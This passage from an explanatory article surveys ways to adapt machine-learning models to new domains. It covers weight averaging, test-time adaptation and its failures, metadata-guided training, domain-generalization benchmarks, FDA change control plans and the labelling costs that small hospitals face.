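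This loss is harmless if the model's only job is to match faces at a border gate. It matters if a company wants one model for several jobs, or if someone tests a general model, fine-tunes it and assumes the earlier test results still apply.

### Averaging the old and new weights

A developer can recover much of the lost robustness by averaging the model's weights before and after fine-tuning. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, use the formula

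θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

where θ₀ stands for the original weights, θ₁ for the fine-tuned ones, and α for a number between 0 and 1. Each weight in the new model is the weighted average of the two corresponding old ones. The result is a single network, so it costs no more to run.

Averaging the weights of two neural networks typically gives a network no better than an untrained one, because the same weight can play a different part in each. But Wortsman and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model stays close enough to its starting point that accuracy remains high in whatever proportion the two are averaged.

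Tests of the method used CLIP with ImageNet and five shifted versions of it. Compared with earlier fine-tuning methods, it raised accuracy by 4 to 6 points on the shifted images and by 1.6 points on ImageNet itself. With α = 0.5, it beat ordinary fine-tuning by 3.5 points on satellite images from new regions and by 6.2 points on images from wildlife cameras at new locations. Across six additional shifts, including these two, accuracy in the domain used for fine-tuning fell by at most 0.3 points.

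The best α depends on the task, but Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 for anyone without further knowledge. A default is useful because a site with only its own test data can't measure how much worse the model performs elsewhere. The researchers found that small changes in the fine-tuning settings could alter robustness a lot, and that they could not tell from accuracy in the home domain which settings were best.

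The method has since spread to language models. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) averages the weights of early and late versions of models fine-tuned on mathematics problems. The late version is more often right on its first attempt, while the early one produces more varied answers. The averaged model keeps much of both advantages.

### Learning from unlabelled inputs

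Labels are often the expensive part of adaptation, so researchers have developed many methods that need only the new domain's inputs. The oldest is pseudo-labelling, in which the model labels the new inputs, keeps the labels it is most confident about, and trains on them as if they were correct. This improves the model if most of those labels are right, but if many are wrong, the model learns its own mistakes and may make more of them in the next round. Deshmukh and colleagues describe this cycle in object detection.

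Feature alignment trains the network to produce similar features in both domains. This can fail for the reasons given in the section on theory, and recent results are mixed. *Who Needs Labels?* (Gardès, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared two alignment methods, DANN and CORAL, with ordinary fine-tuning of the same backbone. On satellite images, accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 40.5% with fine-tuning to about 46% with either alignment method. On wildlife cameras at new locations, the score fell from 43.4 to 38.5 out of 100 with either method.

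Test-time adaptation changes the model while it is in use. The best-known method is Tent, which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, designed for cases where the site has neither labels nor the original training data. Tent lowers the entropy of the model's predictions:

H = −Σ p_c log p_c, summed over the classes c

where p_c is the probability the model gives to class c. Entropy is high when the model hesitates between classes and zero when it is certain of one. With two classes, probabilities of 60% and 40% have an entropy of 0.67, and probabilities of 90% and 10% have an entropy of 0.33. Wang and colleagues chose this objective because confident predictions are more often right.

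1. The system receives a batch of new images, for instance 64 of them.
2. In each normalisation layer, it replaces the stored mean μ and standard deviation σ of every feature with those of the new batch.
3. The layer then turns each feature value x into γ(x − μ)/σ + β, where γ is a scale and β is a shift.
4. After making its predictions, the system adjusts γ and β slightly in the direction that lowers the average entropy, and keeps the new values for the next batch.

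These scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the weights. On ImageNet-C, the test with blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged photographs, Tent's error rate was 44.0%, while replacing only the means and standard deviations gave 49.9%. A classifier trained on photographed house numbers misclassified 18.2% of handwritten digits, and one pass of Tent cut this to 10.0%.

In the opposite direction, from handwritten digits to house numbers, Tent raised the error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%. Tent makes a model more confident in its predictions, which reinforces its errors when most of those predictions are wrong. A method that also used the labelled source data reduced the error rate to 38.7%.

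### When test-time adaptation collapses

Tent's objective is to minimize the entropy of a model's predictions. A model could reach zero entropy by assigning every image to the same class with 100% probability, which would make it useless. Wang and colleagues limit this risk by changing few weights and sharing the changes across a whole batch.

*In search of a generalizable method for source-free domain adaptation* (Triantafillou and Boudiaf, 2023) describes a collapse of this kind with bird sounds. The classifier had been trained on recordings in which someone pointed a microphone at one bird. The new domains were recordings from fixed microphones in places such as Hawaii and Colombia, with wind, rain and several birds at once. Because several species could be present, the classifier gave each one a separate probability, so Tent could reach zero entropy by predicting that no bird was present.

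None of the six established methods in that study consistently beat the unadapted model across the six locations, and they often did much worse. The researchers' own method did consistently better. It trains the model to make the same predictions when some of its neurons are randomly switched off, and encourages it to give similar labels to recordings with similar features. The researchers designed the method for this problem, so other groups still need to test it.

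Adaptation can make even large web-trained models less accurate. Zeng, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation*, applied Tent to CLIP on ImageNet-C. Average accuracy over 15 kinds of image damage rose from 24.5% to 25.2%, but accuracy on images with random (Gaussian) noise fell from 11.1% to 5.2%. The paper's new method averaged 32.2%, the best result in the comparison, but still got about two in three images wrong.

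Other researchers have developed more cautious versions of Tent. EATA skips images with high entropy because learning from them can make the model worse, according to *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024). SAR looks for weights that can change slightly without changing the entropy much, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023).

These precautions reduce the risk, but a site without labels still can't tell whether the adaptation helped, because entropy can fall either way. The site is also running a different model from the one it tested, and with continuous updates the difference grows every day. For a medical device, this is a serious objection even if average accuracy improves.

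### Metadata in place of labels

Many scientific images come with metadata recording when, where and how they were taken. Gardès and colleagues use this metadata to adapt a version of DINOv3 with about 300 million weights. Their method, FINO, continues the model's self-supervised training on unlabelled images from the new field and adds a term for each chosen type of metadata.

The researchers first decide whether a type of metadata is informative or a nuisance. For microscope images of cells, the antibody used for staining is informative because it determines which structures are visible, while for wildlife photographs they treat the time of day as a nuisance. If the metadata are informative, training pulls each image's features towards a typical feature vector for its metadata value, using a formula much like CLIP's. If they are a nuisance, training pushes the features in the opposite direction,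 so that they carry less information about the metadata. The researchers then freeze the backbone and train a small head on labelled images, and the finished model doesn't need metadata.

| Task and score (out of 100) | Frozen DINOv3 | Full fine-tuning with labels | More self-supervised training | The same with metadata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location of proteins in cells (F1) | 42.2 | 52.6 | 60.0 | 61.2 |
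| Wildlife at new camera locations (F1) | 51.4 | 43.4 | 50.0 | 52.9 |
| Satellite images (accuracy in the worst group) | 45.0 | 40.5 | 48.4 | 53.3 |
| Chest X-rays (AUROC × 100) | 75.9 | 80.7 | 81.1 | 81.7 |

On two of the four tasks, both with large shifts, full fine-tuning did worse than leaving the backbone frozen. This agrees with the results of Kumar and colleagues, who used a much older backbone. For cells and X-rays, nearly all of FINO's gain came from the extra training on unlabelled images, and metadata added about a point or less. Metadata helped most with satellite images. For wildlife, FINO beat the frozen backbone by only 1.5 points, and its score varied by about 0.8 between runs.

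The method was particularly good with few labels. With 1% of the labelled cell images, about 940, it scored 50.9, while ordinary fine-tuning scored 29.3. But it still needed labels. Gardès and colleagues used labelled validation images, which for some tasks came from held-out domains, to choose which metadata to encourage and which to suppress. The choice can matter a lot. When they encouraged all 13 types of metadata for the satellite images, the score was 48.4, the same as with none.

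Intuition isn't a reliable way to make that choice. FINO's backbone was trained to record the direction from which an X-ray was taken, but the pneumonia classifier described earlier did better at outside hospitals after being trained to ignore it. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the choice for FINO was based on X-rays from the collection it was trained on.

### Descriptions, examples and retrieval

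A general-purpose language or chat model can adapt to a site without changing its weights. The simplest way is prompting, in which the user describes the task and its local rules. For example, a radiology department could tell the model which findings the department counts as urgent. With in-context examples, the user adds a few solved cases, and the model continues the pattern. With retrieval, software searches a local collection for the documents or past cases most similar to the new case and inserts them into the input.

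These methods can supply context that the input lacks. They suit facts that change often, because a site can replace a document in minutes but would have to retrain a model to update its weights. They also don't change the model's behaviour for other users. But the site pays to process the extra text with every request, and the result depends on whether the search finds the right document and whether the model uses it well.

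In vision, models have often made poor use of such help. In the tests on a hundred unusual datasets, neither written definitions nor example images helped Gemini 2.5 Pro, whereas a little fine-tuning helped other models. *Balancing Foundation Models and Trait-Specific Learning for Forehead-Crease Recognition* (2026) compares chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with systems trained for the task of verifying people by their forehead creases. The chat models could explain their decisions in words, but the trained systems consistently made fewer errors. Newer chat models may narrow this gap, but training on local examples is still the safer choice for a task that depends on fine visual detail.

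### Plain training against specialised methods

All of these methods use something from the new domain. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to train a model on several domains so that it works on an unseen one without adaptation. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested whether such training methods beat plain training, which pools the data from all the training domains and minimises the average error.

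The DomainBed benchmark has seven image collections, each with several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same objects. Its creators held out one domain at a time and trained on the others. They tried 20 random choices of settings for every method and repeated the whole study three times, which required training 45,900 networks.

Plain training averaged 67.0% on the unseen domains. The best of the eight specialised methods averaged 67.2%, and the worst 65.5%. However the researchers chose the settings, no method beat plain training by more than one point on average. Plain training with a larger network, careful tuning and randomly altered training images also beat the best published results on all four collections where they made that comparison. Much of the apparent progress probably came from comparing new methods with a weak baseline.

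The choice of settings mattered on a set of coloured digits in which the link between colour and answer changes between domains. When researchers chose settings with labelled data from the test domain, invariant risk minimisation reached 70.2%, while plain training reached 58.5%. When they had to use data from the training domains, both scored about 52%, so they needed labels from the test domain to identify the better solution that invariant risk minimisation could find.

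Specialised methods have since made modest gains. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports results on four of the DomainBed collections, where plain training averages 59.8% and a newer method, SAGM, averages 61.9% with the same network. Plain training with a more recent backbone also averages 61.9%, but it did five points worse than with the older backbone on camera-trap photographs. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports gains of 2 to 4 points on frozen features. In the one case where the whole network was fine-tuned, its method scored 95.0% and plain training 95.1%, although there was little room for improvement.

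*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reports a similar comparison for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. Dong, Li and colleagues trained 7,402 networks for it. The table gives accuracy in percent and includes a network trained directly on the target domain.

| Task | Plain training | Best specialised method | Trained on the target domain |
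|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in unfamiliar kitchens, video and sound | 59.8 | 64.9 | 71.1 |
| Actions by people, animals and cartoon characters, video and sound | 68.9 | 71.0 | 92.8 |
| Faults in motors, vibration and sound | 69.9 | 78.2 | 99.9 |
| Positive or negative opinions, video, sound and text | 65.6 | 66.6 | 75.2 |

Dong and colleagues call the gains marginal. That seems too harsh for kitchens and motors, but the third column favours the specialised methods because it shows only the best of the eight in each case. The method that did best in the kitchens came last on motors, behind plain training, so a developer who had to choose one in advance could easily have gained nothing.

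The last column is the most relevant for deciding whether to adapt. For motors, data from the target domain removed nearly all the errors, while the best method without it still got more than a fifth of cases wrong.

Web-trained models have also made the older standard benchmarks less informative. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) finds that the domains in these benchmarks are not well separated, and that CLIP scores highly on them without further training, possibly because its pretraining data included similar images.

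### Adapting the site to the model

Sometimes it is cheaper to make the new domain look like the old one than to adapt the model. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Computer Vision Model Generalization in Warehouse Facilities*, tried this at Amazon, where teams often have to mount cameras, collect and label images, and train and deploy a model again at each warehouse. They trained models in a laboratory to find bent or misplaced forks on a lift that carries goods between floors. At a working warehouse, they placed the camera to match the laboratory's view as closely as possible, and took each picture when the fork reached a position familiar from the laboratory.

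Three detectors had nearly identical scores in the laboratory, between 94.9 and 96.1 out of 100. On 1,089 images from the warehouse, one was right 93.4% of the time, another 63.4% and the third 3.2%. Even with the view carefully matched, the laboratory scores did not predict which detector would work there. For each detector, the accuracy and the false-alarm rate add up to exactly 100%, which implies that every fork in the warehouse test was normal. The 93.4% therefore does not measure how many damaged forks the system would catch.

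At a second warehouse, existing wiring prevented the team from mounting the camera where they needed it. They estimated a model would need more than 100,000 training images to handle the varied backgrounds there. Amazon had not put the experimental system into production.

### Sharing the recipe instead of the model

nnU-Net is a well-known example from medical imaging of a procedure that carries over to new datasets even though the trained weights do not. This free program from the German Cancer Research Center trains networks to outline organs, tumours and other structures in scans. Given a set of labelled scans, it measures their size, resolution and range of brightness, then uses fixed rules to design the network and its training. It trains several versions, compares them on held-out parts of the data and keeps the best one or a combination. Isensee and colleagues reported in 2021 that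 nnU-Net beat most existing methods on 23 public datasets without manual changes. This is good evidence for only the weakest grade of universality, because each dataset had its own weights.

Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, argues that hospitals should generally work this way. In Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don't Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022), he distinguishes between models based on biology and models that depend on how a hospital operates. A model that predicts heart disease from physiological measurements should work for everyone. A model that predicts hospital readmission also depends on admission rules, discharge planning and how people use health care. Shah would be suspicious if such a model worked equally well in Palo Alto and Mumbai.

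He therefore wants hospitals to share recipes, meaning the steps and software for training and testing a model on local data. He thinks incentives help sustain the demand for models that work everywhere. Journal reviewers reject models that work at only one site, even if they are useful there, and vendors earn more if they can "learn the model once and sell it 10 times". Epic's second sepsis model, which hospitals could tune to their own records, came close to his proposal.

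Evidence from earlier sections only partly supports Shah's argument. Shah counts sepsis among the predictions that shouldn't be expected to carry over, yet Sepsis Watch ranked patients in Ohio about as well as in North Carolina, apparently without retraining. Its inputs include vital signs and blood tests, so it may fall on the biological side of his distinction. But whether a model carries over also depends on how each hospital measures the biology. A tumour is the same disease in every hospital, yet pathology models still make errors because laboratories stain and scan tissue differently.

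### Changing a regulated model

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many medical models as devices. A manufacturer that changes a device significantly may have to apply for authorisation again, which discourages updates and local tuning. In 2022 Congress changed the law to let manufacturers include a predetermined change control plan in their original application. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without applying again.

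A plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA's guidance allows both updates that apply to every copy of a device and updates that differ between sites. For example, a plan could let each hospital reset its alarm threshold within a stated range if a test on a specified number of local patients shows that the model still detects enough of those who are ill.

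Such a plan works for methods with a limited effect, such as setting a new threshold, replacing the final layer or retraining with a fixed recipe. It works poorly for continuous test-time adaptation, because each change must be tested before use. It also can't cover a shift that the manufacturer didn't anticipate.

### Who can afford local adaptation?

Computation is often the smallest cost, since a hospital can train a linear layer on an ordinary computer. Labels cost more because someone qualified has to make them. Testing also needs labels, which puts small sites at a disadvantage that better algorithms can't remove.

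Suppose a site wants to check that a sepsis model catches about 90% of septic patients. With 100 septic patients, the standard error is 3 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be between 84% and 96%. At the largest of the Ohio emergency departments that tested Sepsis Watch, 3.8% of encounters involved sepsis, so collecting 100 cases takes about 2,600 encounters. At the small standalone department, where the share was 1.1%, it takes about 9,100. If the department also wants to set its own threshold, it needs more cases, because testing the threshold on the same patients used to set it would make it look better than it is.

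Adapted models need continuing work. Patients, equipment and coding rules change, so someone has to keep comparing predictions with outcomes. When the vendor releases a new base model, every site with its own fine-tuned version has to adapt and test again. A vendor with 100 such customers has 100 models to maintain, and a fault found in one may or may not exist in the others. A hospital that changes only the threshold still has some of this work, but much less.

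A small site can get by with fewer labels of its own if it combines them with data from elsewhere or pools labels with similar hospitals. It can also choose a method that adjusts only a few parameters, since estimating two numbers takes fewer cases than estimating a million weights. If it can't collect enough cases even to test the adapted model, local adaptation may do more harm than good. A fixed model that has worked at many comparable hospitals is probably better for that site, even if a large teaching hospital could improve on it.
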